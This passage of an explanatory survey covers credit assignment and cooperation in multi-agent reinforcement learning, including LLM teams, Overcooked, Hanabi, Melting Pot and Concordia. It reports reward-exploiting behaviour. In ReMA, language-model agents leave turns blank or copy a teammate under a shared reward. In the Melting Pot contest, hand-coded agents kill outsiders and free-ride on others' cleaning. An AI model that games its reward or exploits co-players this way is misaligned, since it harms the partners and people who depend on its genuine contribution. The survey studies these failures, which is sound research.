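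The derivation is loose because it takes the gradient of a reward that is a fixed number, on the grounds that the partner's changing policy determines whether the agent receives it. The experiments support self-correction better than the derivation does. Over 26,000 episodes, all the policy-gradient variants reached fairly high success rates, and self-correction had the lowest variance. Reversing the sign of the correction term made agents compete for the key, which suggests that the term does more than smooth out learning.

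Self-correction also did better than LOLA, an older method in which an agent anticipates how its partner will learn. LOLA needs access to the partner's policy, and it was less stable here. The methods differ considerably in what they need to know about other agents:

| Method | What training needs | Result on the hidden-gift task |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | The team's return without the agent | Not tested |
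| COMA | Everyone's actions, for a shared critic | Failed |
| VDN | Everyone's values, trained together | Failed |
| QMIX | The same, plus the overall state | Failed |
| LOLA | The partner's policy | Succeeded, but unstable |
| Self-correction | Which part of the reward is collective | Succeeded, with the lowest variance |

The last two methods used the agent's own previous action as an input. Self-correction needs no information about the partner because it assumes that both agents are learning the same policy. That assumption is reasonable when they train together, but less so with an unfamiliar partner. When only one agent used self-correction, the pair succeeded later and less often, although the variance stayed low.

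### Language models on a team reward

Developers now train teams of language models on a single score for the final result, and lazy agents have reappeared. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists the problem as one of five recurring ways such teams exploit their rewards.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a team of two agents that solves mathematics problems. One agent plans, the other carries out the plan, and both receive the same reward for the final answer. The second agent often left its turn blank or copied the first. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to that agent's message and recorded how much the next message changed. The second agent's influence fell almost to zero during training. The team's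 average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 52.0 per cent, lower than the 55.1 per cent achieved by a single agent trained alone.

Part of the cause was a flaw in the learning rule, which divided each conversation's update by its number of turns to avoid favouring long conversations. If a two-turn and a six-turn conversation earn the same reward, each turn in the short one gets three times the weight. Blank replies tended to shorten conversations, so training favoured them. Zhang and colleagues removed the division, rewarded messages that influenced later steps, and taught the second agent to discard bad work and start again. Accuracy rose to 58.4 per cent. As with the influence rewards in Cleanup, a message can have a large effect without being helpful, so this method still relies on the reward for a correct answer.

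Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply a difference reward to a similar pair, a Thinker and a Solver, in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets nothing. On the benchmark MATH500, this beat a shared reward for all four models in the main comparison, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, one model gained 10 points and another lost 12.5. The method needs extra computation, and it cannot score the Solver in the same way, because without the Solver there is no answer to mark.

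Another option is to add an individual reward for each role, as *Stronger-MAS* (2025) does for a programmer and a tester. This resembles the combination that worked best in the hidden-gift task, but somebody has to design a good reward for every role.

Avalon-M1, a language model trained to work in organisations of up to nine agents, is the main evidence that a plain team reward can be enough. Zarov and colleagues trained it without estimating what each agent contributed, yet the share of runs in which an agent planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 per cent to nearly 60 per cent, and the share with at least one peer review rose from 40 to 67 per cent. The training required a lot of data. Each update used at least 200 groups of 16 runs, and later as many as 900 groups, but Zarov and colleagues think even this was too few to average out the noise efficiently. They doubt that the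 method alone will scale to hundreds of agents.

The helpfulness did not carry over reliably to other games. In a stag hunt, choosing the hare guarantees a small reward, while choosing the stag brings a larger one only if at least six of the eight players do so. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. In their reasoning, the agents increasingly worried that too few others would join in, but they showed no increase in selfishness. In a public goods game without punishment, contributions rose to 81 per cent of what players held, fell to 31 per cent, and ended near 50 per cent, about where they had started.

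A team can also score well while one agent does almost nothing. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained small language models on team rewards in three grid games. The models chose from a menu of short tasks, such as picking up an onion, and a program carried out the movements. In Cleanup, three of seven agents became cleaners, three ate apples, and one hardly moved. The agents needed some trainable weights of their own to divide the work this way. When they all shared the same trainable weights, the team collected 0.1 apples per episode instead of 93. Avalon-M1's agents share all their weights, but each receives a description of its role.

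In Harvest, by contrast, the score understated cooperation. Training raised the number of apples only from 77 to 98, but untrained agents had destroyed all six patches by about step 200, while trained agents kept two or three alive until the end, at step 400.

The third game was Overcooked, in which two cooks make and deliver soup. In a kitchen where each cook could reach everything, the trained pair delivered 6.8 soups per episode. One cook did most of the work, while the other chose to wait 72 per cent of the time, and they never passed each other anything. The second cook was probably contributing something, because the busier cook delivered only 4 soups when it worked alone, so Mao and Perrault's description of the pair as one worker and one idler is slightly too strong. In a second kitchen, where neither cook could make soup without ingredients or equipment on the other's side, a pair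 trained the same way delivered 7.6 soups, while either cook alone delivered none.

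## Overcooked and Hanabi: teams that fail with new partners

In the hidden-gift task, agents with a common goal rarely learn to help each other. In Overcooked and Hanabi, agents learn to play together very well, but many fail when their partner is a person or an agent from another training run. Conflicting interests don't explain these failures, because all players receive the same reward.

### The two games

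Overcooked is a video game about running a restaurant kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both cooks receive 20 points for each soup served. The five original kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily get in each other's way. Coordination Ring is a loop, where cooks going in opposite directions will run into each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone.

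Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who see every hand but their own. Together they try to build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint, which identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. The team starts with eight hints and regains one with each discard. The team scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25, but three wrong plays end the game with a score of 0.

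The team never has enough hints to describe every card, so good players read more into a hint than its literal content. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) give the example of a player who learns that one of their cards is red. The player can guess that the card is playable now, since their partner would otherwise have had little reason to mention it. But two players could just as well agree that "red" means "discard your oldest card".

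### How self-play settles on private conventions

A two-button game shows how such agreements arise without anyone planning them. Two players each press left or right at the same time. Each gets 1 point if they press the same button and 0 otherwise. If a player's partner presses left with probability *p*, the player earns *p* points on average by pressing left and 1 − *p* by pressing right.

At *p* = 0.5, neither button is better. In self-play, however, both players use the same policy. If chance moves *p* to 0.52, left earns 0.04 more than right, so training makes both players more likely to press left. This increases left's advantage, and the process continues until both always press it. If chance had moved *p* to 0.48, both would have ended up always pressing right.

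| | Partner from a left-pressing team | Partner from a right-pressing team |
|---|---|---|
| **Player from a left-pressing team** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player from a right-pressing team** | 0 | 1 |

Each team scores a perfect 1 in training, but a mixed pair scores 0 every time. More self-play will not help, because a player whose partner always presses left loses a point whenever it tries right. If J(π, π′) is the expected team return when one player uses policy π and the other uses π′, then self-play looks for

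$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\pi)$$

A partner with a different policy does not appear in this formula.

Self-play has nonetheless produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small examples. In a competitive game, an agent chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, an agent chooses a move that earns 8 points if its partner replies well, but only 1 otherwise. An unexpected move by an opponent tends to help the agent, while an unexpected move by a partner hurts both players.

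### The drop with people and with separately trained agents

To test this in Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the data. They used one model as a training partner for a reinforcement learning agent and the other to simulate a person in the tests. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the simulated person. With that partner, they struggled to match an agent that only imitated human play.

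The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agent in three kitchens and about as well as the best self-play-style agent in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant, but smaller than in the simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect people learned to work around their partners. In Coordination Ring, for example, self-play agents played as if traffic would flow in one direction and kept colliding with a person who went the other way until the person gave up. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup there while the person filled the bottom one.

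In Hanabi the drop was even larger. Bard and colleagues took the ten best two-player agents from 50 separate training runs and paired them with one another. Each agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply in the mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any of the others. The agents used hints to mean different things. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was safe to discard, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

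In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with twelve agents trained by a stronger method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with one another. In one pair, the first agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but the second interpreted it as "play your second card".

### Other-play: removing arbitrary choices

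Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, makes use of a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable. During training, each player therefore sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so that a hint of red from one player may reach the other as blue. A convention that gives red a special meaning then stops working. If φ is a random relabelling, the agent looks for

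$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\left[J(\pi,\varphi(\pi))\right]$$

Other-play cannot solve the two-button game. Relabelling swaps the partner's buttons half the time, so every policy averages 0.5. But if a third button gives 0.9 when both players press it, other-play chooses that one, because it is the only button a stranger can single out without prior agreement. Hu and colleagues ran a version with ten levers, nine worth 1 point and one worth 0.9. Self-play agents scored 1 in training and failed completely with agents from other runs. Other-play agents scored 0.9 in both cases.

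In Hanabi, other-play raised the average score with separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32, and the score with the agent's own training partner hardly changed. When the agents also learned to predict whether their cards were playable, the score with separately trained agents rose to 22.07.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best of these agents and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, under a rule that let teams keep their points after a third mistake. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training). A high score with such similar agents is therefore weak evidence that an agent can play with people.

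Other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, which is easy for card colours and harder for a kitchen. Its relabelling also removes only conventions that depend on the labels. For example, one of the other-play agents used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which would confuse a stranger just as much.

### Training with varied partners

Another remedy is to let the agent meet many conventions in training. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their method fictitious co-play. They first trained 32 Overcooked agents separately in self-play and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent with this population P of partners, which no longer learned:

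$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_p\sim P}\left[J(\pi,\pi_p)\right]$$

Because the 32 runs settled on different conventions, the new agent has to work out which one its partner is using. In a repeated two-button game, it could learn to copy the partner's last press. The less trained versions stand in for partners with less skill. Including them in training raised the number of soups delivered per episode from 4.7 to 10.6 with a simulated person, and from 1.0 to 8.6 with a partner that acted at random.

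In a study with 114 people, the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human play. People also preferred it as a partner. It used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

### Training one pair in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn arbitrary layouts. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tried this. Their agents trained only with copies of themselves, but a program drew a new kitchen *m* for each episode from a huge set M:

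$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim M}\left[J(\pi,\pi;m)\right]$$

A habit such as staying out of the other cook's way is useful in almost any kitchen, unlike one tied to a single layout, such as walking to the third square from the left.

The researchers left the five original kitchens out of their cross-environment agents' training and used them for tests. They compared these agents with others that had trained in those kitchens, including ones trained by fictitious co-play and by E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner act partly at random. All the agents played with partners from separate training runs. The cross-environment agents scored higher in simulation, even though the kitchens were new to them as well as the partners.

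The difference was starker in 100 kitchens that none of the agents had seen. Fictitious co-play and E3T scored 0 in every one. Training with varied partners had prepared these agents for new partners but not for even slightly different layouts. Adapting to new partners and adapting to new layouts can also conflict. When Jha and colleagues gave their agents extra training in a single kitchen, the agents did better with new partners there but worse in new kitchens.

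Eighty people then played in the two hardest original kitchens. The cross-environment agents scored higher with these players than fictitious co-play did, but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. The players still rated the cross-environment agents as better partners than E3T and collided with them less often.

Varied environments do not always prevent private conventions. Zhang and Liang tested the method on a foraging task, similar to the two-button game, in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with goals in many positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. A rule for choosing a goal, such as "take the upper one", can work in every layout, but a new partner may not know it.

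Zhang and Liang's own method, which varies both the partners and the environments, scored about twice as high when the partner and the goal positions were both new. Combining the two kinds of variety is difficult. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's random partner behaviour to their own method, the average score in the five original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. Zhang and Liang also had their agent predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating the partner's move, and it performed worse without this task. In two kitchens where the agent had not trained, 73 people scored higher with it than with agents from five other methods. Those five did not include E3T, which had outscored cross-environment training, so it is unclear whether Zhang and Liang's method beats E3T.

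### Newer tests and programs written by language models

*OvercookedV2* (2025) examined why scores drop with new partners and concluded that the original Overcooked is inadequate for comparing methods. One weakness, according to *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), is that the five original kitchens offer only onions and a single recipe, so an agent needs to work out where its partner is going but never what its partner is cooking. OvercookedV2 adds ingredients, changing recipes, and cooks who can see only the squares around them.

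The older remedies do poorly in the new version. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from having language models write computer programs that play the game. Each model received the rules, tools for writing and running code, and up to two hours to produce a program that would cooperate with independently written partners. It could test its drafts only by having them play with copies of themselves. The language model did not learn anything during this process and took no part in the games.

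The table shows average scores in two of the six kitchens. In the second, cooks have to establish a convention during the game. "Own" means the partner from the same run, and "other" means a partner from a separate run of the same method. Scores can be negative because the game has penalties.

| Method | First kitchen, own | First kitchen, other | Second kitchen, own | Second kitchen, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
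| Self-play | 172 | 36 | 145 | −81 |
| Other-play | 149 | 47 | 121 | −3 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22 | 1 | 35 | 6 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 | 161 | 155 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 | 174 | 172 |

Programs written by different models also worked well together. Chirra and colleagues accept that it may help that language models are trained on much of the same text. They argue that memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens or describe their difficulties, and the programs also did well in two kitchens the researchers designed themselves.

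Hanabi allows a closer comparison with human play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides bots trained on more than 100,000 games between people. Chirra and colleagues used these bots and the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows a published set of conventions that human players use. The scores are for two-player games, and a team that loses all its lives gets 0.

| Player | Own partner | Partner from another run | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
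|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with more random choices in training | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, with the conventions explained | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The second row shows why pairing agents from separate runs is not enough. Those agents agreed with one another almost perfectly, but their shared convention did not work with human-like partners. In the last row, which combines both approaches, a neural network learned by self-play with an added incentive to choose the moves that Astra's program would have chosen. This incentive steered the network towards the human conventions that the program followed, and billions of steps of practice supplied the precision that the program lacked. No people took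 part in these tests, so the results with human-like bots still need checking with human players.

Language models that play Hanabi directly also play well with unfamiliar partners more easily than traditional agents do. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 of them and found that when two different models played together, they reliably scored between what each achieved with copies of itself. By contrast, two of Hu and colleagues' self-play agents could each score about 24 with their own partners but almost nothing together. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* also found that fine-tuning a small model on Hanabi data made it better at other kinds of task, including reasoning about time and following instructions. This shows that ability transferred between tasks, but not that the model became more willing to cooperate at its own expense.

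### Motive or skill

Players in these games share one score, so an agent gains nothing by withholding help from a new partner. Most of the failures therefore look like failures of skill, in which the agent cannot tell what its partner means or is about to do. The best evidence comes from Claude Fable 5.1's Hanabi programs. When Chirra and colleagues explained the human conventions to the model, its programs' average score with the Will-Hanabi bot rose from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The goal stayed the same, and only the model's knowledge of possible partners changed.

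But general ability is not enough, because the objective determines how an agent uses it. Chirra and colleagues also asked language models to write Overcooked programs that would score as highly as possible with copies of themselves. More capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies, but whose scores fell more when they were paired with programs from other runs. When the task was instead to work with strangers, more capable models did better at that. An instruction to maximise the team's score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is on the team. In self-play, the team is the agent and its copy, so a fully cooperative objective can produce an agent that cooperates only with partners it knows.

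Success with strangers is equally weak evidence of good will, because a shared reward gives selfish and generous agents the same reason to help, as in Cogs vs Clips. Researchers can tell the two apart only in games with conflicting interests, such as those in Melting Pot.

An agent's motive matters when its partner wants something that the score leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to cook tomato soup in a kitchen where onion soup is quicker. A fictitious co-play agent spoils the person's plan because all its training partners had learned to make onion soup. Part of the problem is inexperience, which the paper addresses by including partners with such preferences in training. But the agent is still rewarded for the soups, not for satisfying the person's wishes, so it has a reason to help make tomato soup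 only if resisting would lose it points.

The team's score also may not reflect how people feel about a partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that the final score in Hanabi only weakly predicts how much people like their AI teammate. In Overcooked, an agent that blocks a corridor until the person gives way loses a few seconds of cooking time, but its reward does not include the person's annoyance.

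## Melting Pot and Concordia: tests with unfamiliar co-players

In Overcooked and Hanabi, all the players want the same result, so a test with strangers mainly measures skill. Melting Pot, a suite of grid games from the AI company DeepMind, extends such tests to games where the players' interests conflict. An agent then has to judge whether a stranger will cooperate and decide what to do if it won't. In these tests, agents trained on the group's reward scored lower on average than agents trained on their own reward.

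### Substrates, scenarios and scores

Melting Pot tests agents in the same game they trained in and changes only the other players. The game's map and rules are called the substrate, and developers can train their agents in it for as long as they like. A scenario combines the substrate with a background population of unfamiliar agents, which fill some of the player slots. The agents being tested, which no longer learn, are called the focal population.

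Leibo and colleagues released the first version of Melting Pot in 2021, with 21 substrates for two to sixteen players and more than 80 scenarios. They varied the co-players rather than the environments partly to save work. Building a new environment is much like building a new computer game, whereas reinforcement learning can produce new co-players for an existing one. For example, the designers train a background agent to clean the river in Cleanup by rewarding it for cleaning. For more complicated behaviour, such as cleaning only while others are cleaning, they train one agent to pursue several goals and write a short script that switches between them.

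A scenario's score is the mean individual return of the focal players. If F is the set of focal players and *m* is their number, then

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in F}R_i$$

averaged over many episodes. The background players' returns do not count. Agapiou and colleagues, who expanded the suite in 2022, explain that adding up everybody's rewards would not work in every game, because in a zero-sum game the total is always 0.

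Focal agents may be in the majority or the minority. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or common on the roads. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents, and the test measures whether they still cooperate successfully when a few unfamiliar agents join. In visitor mode, background agents are the majority, and a focal agent often has to adapt to their habits. The 2021 version also has a universalization test, in which every player is a copy of the same focal agent. An agent that eats apples and relies on others to clean does badly in this test because nobody cleans.

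### One scenario from start to score

Melting Pot's version of Cleanup has seven players, who train together for a billion steps each. In one resident scenario, four players are focal and the other three are background agents that eat apples and never clean. The test draws each focal player at random from the seven trained agents, so the same agent can appear twice.

If four focal players collect 0, 10, 40 and 62 apples in an episode and three free-riders collect 90 each, the score is the focal players' average, 112 ÷ 4 = 28. It excludes the free-riders' 270 apples, even though those grew only because the focal players cleaned the river.

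In the real experiment, all three of the learning algorithms that Leibo and colleagues tested scored 0 in this scenario after training on own reward. Prosocial versions of the same algorithms, which trained on the group's mean reward, scored 3.5, 18.7 and 28.4. To make scenarios comparable, the researchers rescale each score *x* so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

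This turns 18.7 into 0.66 and 28.4 into 1. A score of 1 means only that no other agent did better. The agents that scored 28.4 had collected 188.6 apples each when they played with their training partners.

Part of that drop may come from breaking up a familiar team, as well as from the free-riders. In the universalization test, these agents collected only 13.5 apples each, which suggests that many had specialised. If two of the seven trained agents do all the cleaning, for instance, four random draws miss both about 26 per cent of the time. Leibo and colleagues deliberately penalise fixed specialisation because a population that depends on particular members is fragile.

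To estimate a rough upper limit on each scenario's score, the researchers also trained an "exploiter", an agent that learned in the test scenario itself from its own reward. The exploiter also scored 0 in this scenario. It did not learn to clean, even after up to a billion steps of training with these free-riders.

### Own reward compared with group reward

The three algorithms were A3C, an established general-purpose method; V-MPO, a newer one; and OPRE, a method designed for games with other agents. V-MPO scored highest on average, followed by OPRE and then A3C. V-MPO's advantage came from competitive games. The three did about equally well in games with mixed motives, where the choice of reward often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The table shows V-MPO's mean focal returns, which are comparable within a game but not between games.

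| Game and co-players | Own reward | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup:** training partners | 0 | 188.6 |
| Visiting four agents that mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Joined by three free-riders | 0 | 28.4 |
| Joined by one agent that cleans if another does | 65.8 | 250.5 |
| **Commons Harvest:** training partners | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Joined by two over-harvesters | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Joined by six over-harvesters | 15.9 | 13.4 |
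| **Prisoner's Dilemma:** training partners | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Visiting seven unconditional cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| **Stag Hunt:** training partners | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| Visiting seven hare hunters | 20.8 | 3.7 |
| **Metabolic Cycles:** training partners | 185.6 | 73.7 |

Prosocial training helped most in Cleanup, where only the prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random play. Agents trained on their own reward earned nothing with one another because too few of them cleaned, but they earned 280.5 each when they visited agents that cleaned for them. Among agents trained with OPRE, those trained on their own reward outscored the prosocial ones in that scenario, by 330.6 to 290.7.

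In Commons Harvest, a sixteen-player version of Harvest, the benefit of prosocial training shrank as over-harvesters joined. With training partners, the prosocial agents earned four times as much as the own-reward agents. With two over-harvesters among the sixteen players, they earned about one and a half times as much, and with six they earned less than the own-reward agents. Restraint helps an agent only if others don't take the apples it leaves. The own-reward agents had little reward to lose because they already stripped the orchard among themselves, and in training they earned about half as much as agents that moved at random.

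The Prisoner's Dilemma takes place on a map where eight players pick up "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one player hits another with a beam, both receive rewards based on the tokens they carry. The usual payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. If a player with three cooperate tokens and one defect token meets a player with only cooperate tokens, the first gets 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.25 and the second gets 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. The player with the lower payoff then leaves the game for 200 of its 1,000 steps.

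Own-reward agents scored high when visiting unconditional cooperators because they could defect against all of them. The prosocial agents' low score is harder to explain, since cooperators should do well together, but the removal rule may be part of the reason. After a tie, the player that was hit leaves, so a cooperator that is slow to fire misses much of the game, while a defector that meets cooperators always stays in.

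In Stag Hunt, hunting stag pays 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 if the partner hunts hare, while hunting hare always pays 2. The prosocial agents scored poorly in the tests because they had not learned to switch to hares when nobody would join them. Leibo and colleagues explain the poor scores by saying that defectors could exploit these agents, but that fits the Prisoner's Dilemma better, because a hare hunter gains nothing when its partner hunts stag.

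In Metabolic Cycles, agents carry molecules to keep two food-producing reactions running. There is little conflict of interest, since everyone benefits if both reactions continue. Prosocial training, which gives agents a shared reward, still did badly even among familiar partners, and with OPRE it reduced the mean return from 237.9 to 5.1. The shared reward made these agents less useful to others. Leibo and colleagues attribute such results to problems with credit assignment and to lazy agents.

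### The larger suite and training for strangers

The 2021 comparison used one training run per algorithm and reward in each game. Agapiou and colleagues repeated it with three runs in a suite that had grown to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Prosocial agents again scored lower overall. They did best in Cleanup, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest. The Stag Hunt result suggests that sharing rewards does not inevitably lead to the earlier failure in that game.

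A3C, now called ACB, also moved from last place to first among the algorithms, probably because the researchers had added a component that keeps rewards of very different sizes on a common scale. V-MPO already had this component in 2021, which may explain its earlier advantage.

Agapiou and colleagues warn that rescaled scores can mislead. In the game Coins, random play does so badly that every trained agent looks good by comparison, although none learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, an agent that moved at random outscored every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent cooks in the background population.

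Agents are not allowed to train with the background population, so developers have to find varied co-players elsewhere. *RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses the agents' own past policies. During training, it saves copies of all the policies and sorts them into ranges by the return the group was earning at the time. If each range covers 10 points, a policy from a group that earned 47 is stored with those from 40 to 50. At the start of some episodes, each player receives a policy from a randomly chosen range, so weak and strong policies are used in the same game.

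In six Melting Pot games, training agents with saved past policies as partners raised test performance by up to 402 per cent on average. Fictitious co-play in Overcooked similarly used partners from different stages of training. However, saved policies contain only behaviour that the agents have already tried. If the agents never retaliated against defectors, for example, training with these policies would not prepare them for a partner that does.

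### The 2023 contest

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report the results of a public competition that ran in 2023. They wanted to promote cooperative intelligence, by which they mean how well an agent can reach its own goals while also raising the welfare of the group as a whole, across many environments and kinds of co-player. The contest used four games:

- **Cleanup**, with seven players.
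- **Prisoner's Dilemma**, the eight-player version with tokens.
- **Allelopathic Harvest**, in which sixteen players plant berries. Berries ripen faster when most have the same colour, but players disagree about which colour is best.
- **Territory: Rooms**, in which nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards from walls they have claimed. They can also destroy walls and permanently remove other players.

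More than 600 people took part, and 23 teams reached the final evaluation. Their agents played 80 episodes in each of 51 scenarios that the organisers had kept back. Teams had earlier received scores from 12 of these scenarios and could adjust their agents in response, so the test was not completely blind.

Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline algorithm. The leading teams' confidence intervals hardly overlapped, so their order is unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps became much smaller when Trivedi and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the results, which suggests that a minority of very good or very bad episodes accounted for much of the difference.

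The winning team wrote rules by hand for each game, without using machine learning, and improved them by watching where they failed. Other successful entries combined several reinforcement learning methods, added rewards for useful behaviour, or imitated examples before learning by trial and error. One team trained its agents on the sum of all rewards and used value decomposition to assign credit. In Cleanup, it also trained them alongside selfish background players, because agents that had never met competitors behaved badly.

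Several of the winner's rules depended on telling its own agents from strangers. In Territory, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treated any neighbour that did not do the same as an outsider. The agents attacked outsiders and took their territory. Trivedi and colleagues describe a video in which two focal agents kill the only background agent and share the land. In Cleanup, the winner's agents lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the river became cleaners. Each stopped cleaning once it had seen enough other players in the water, leaving the work to background agents that cleaned in response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents preferred defect tokens.

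An invented example shows why the score rewards such behaviour. Suppose eight focal players and one outsider each earn 100 in Territory. If the eight kill the outsider and take its land, but the fight destroys walls worth 30, the total falls from 900 to 870, while the focal score rises from 100 to 108.75.

Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns, especially when the teams' agents followed hand-written rules. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that they had not expected such rules and that scoring teams on several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial strategies. Ranking teams separately in each game would also have helped, since the top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others.

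### Concordia: negotiation and collective action in language

A successor contest tested agents in language instead of on grids. It used Concordia, an open-source program from Google DeepMind in which language models play characters. An agent writes what it wants to do, such as offering a price or joining a strike. A game master, which is part of the program, decides what happens, tells each character what it observes and calculates the scores. Agents can therefore try actions that the designers didn't list in advance, although the outcome depends on the game master's judgement.

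The contest was part of NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. In a paper published in December 2025, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe its five kinds of situation:

| Situation | What the agents have to do |
|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Agree with friends on a pub, although they prefer different ones and some may be closed |
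| Haggling | Negotiate prices with other fruit merchants over several rounds |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages that face raiders, and satisfy the villagers at home |
| Reality Show | Discuss strategy and then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt |

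In the strike, workers who stay at their jobs keep their pay and still benefit if the strikers win higher pay. The strike is a public goods dilemma like Cleanup, but workers can try to persuade one another to strike.

Smith and colleagues tried to avoid rewarding exploitation. They decided in advance which strategies in each situation counted as cooperative, and based an agent's score on the proportion of players that cooperated jointly. In most scenarios, an agent should therefore do well only by finding deals that also benefit others. The organisers added some uncooperative populations to check that agents could protect themselves.

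Of 197 participants, 25 teams submitted agents. The teams all had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so entries differed only in the code the teams wrote around it. This code could store memories, do calculations or change how a situation was presented to the model. In the evaluation, agents faced new times, places and background characters, and the best ones then played with one another.

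The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario) to 1 (the highest). Results varied greatly between scenarios, and in one the average was close to 0.9. Only five agents scored significantly higher than a baseline called the rational agent. Most of the others did about as well as the baseline or significantly worse.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the ability that best separated the top agents from the baseline. The weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

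Smith and colleagues interpret the lower scores as evidence that the benchmark measures cooperation. That is plausible, but those scenarios may also have been harder for a small model for other reasons, such as having more text to keep track of. The researchers themselves found that some agents became distracted or lost sight of their goals, and they attribute many of these failures to the model. Several teams also reported much higher scores in development than in the evaluation, which suggests that they had fitted their code to the practice scenarios. Because the contest used a single small model from 2024, its scores are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

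### OpenSocialJax: hidden rules and new layouts

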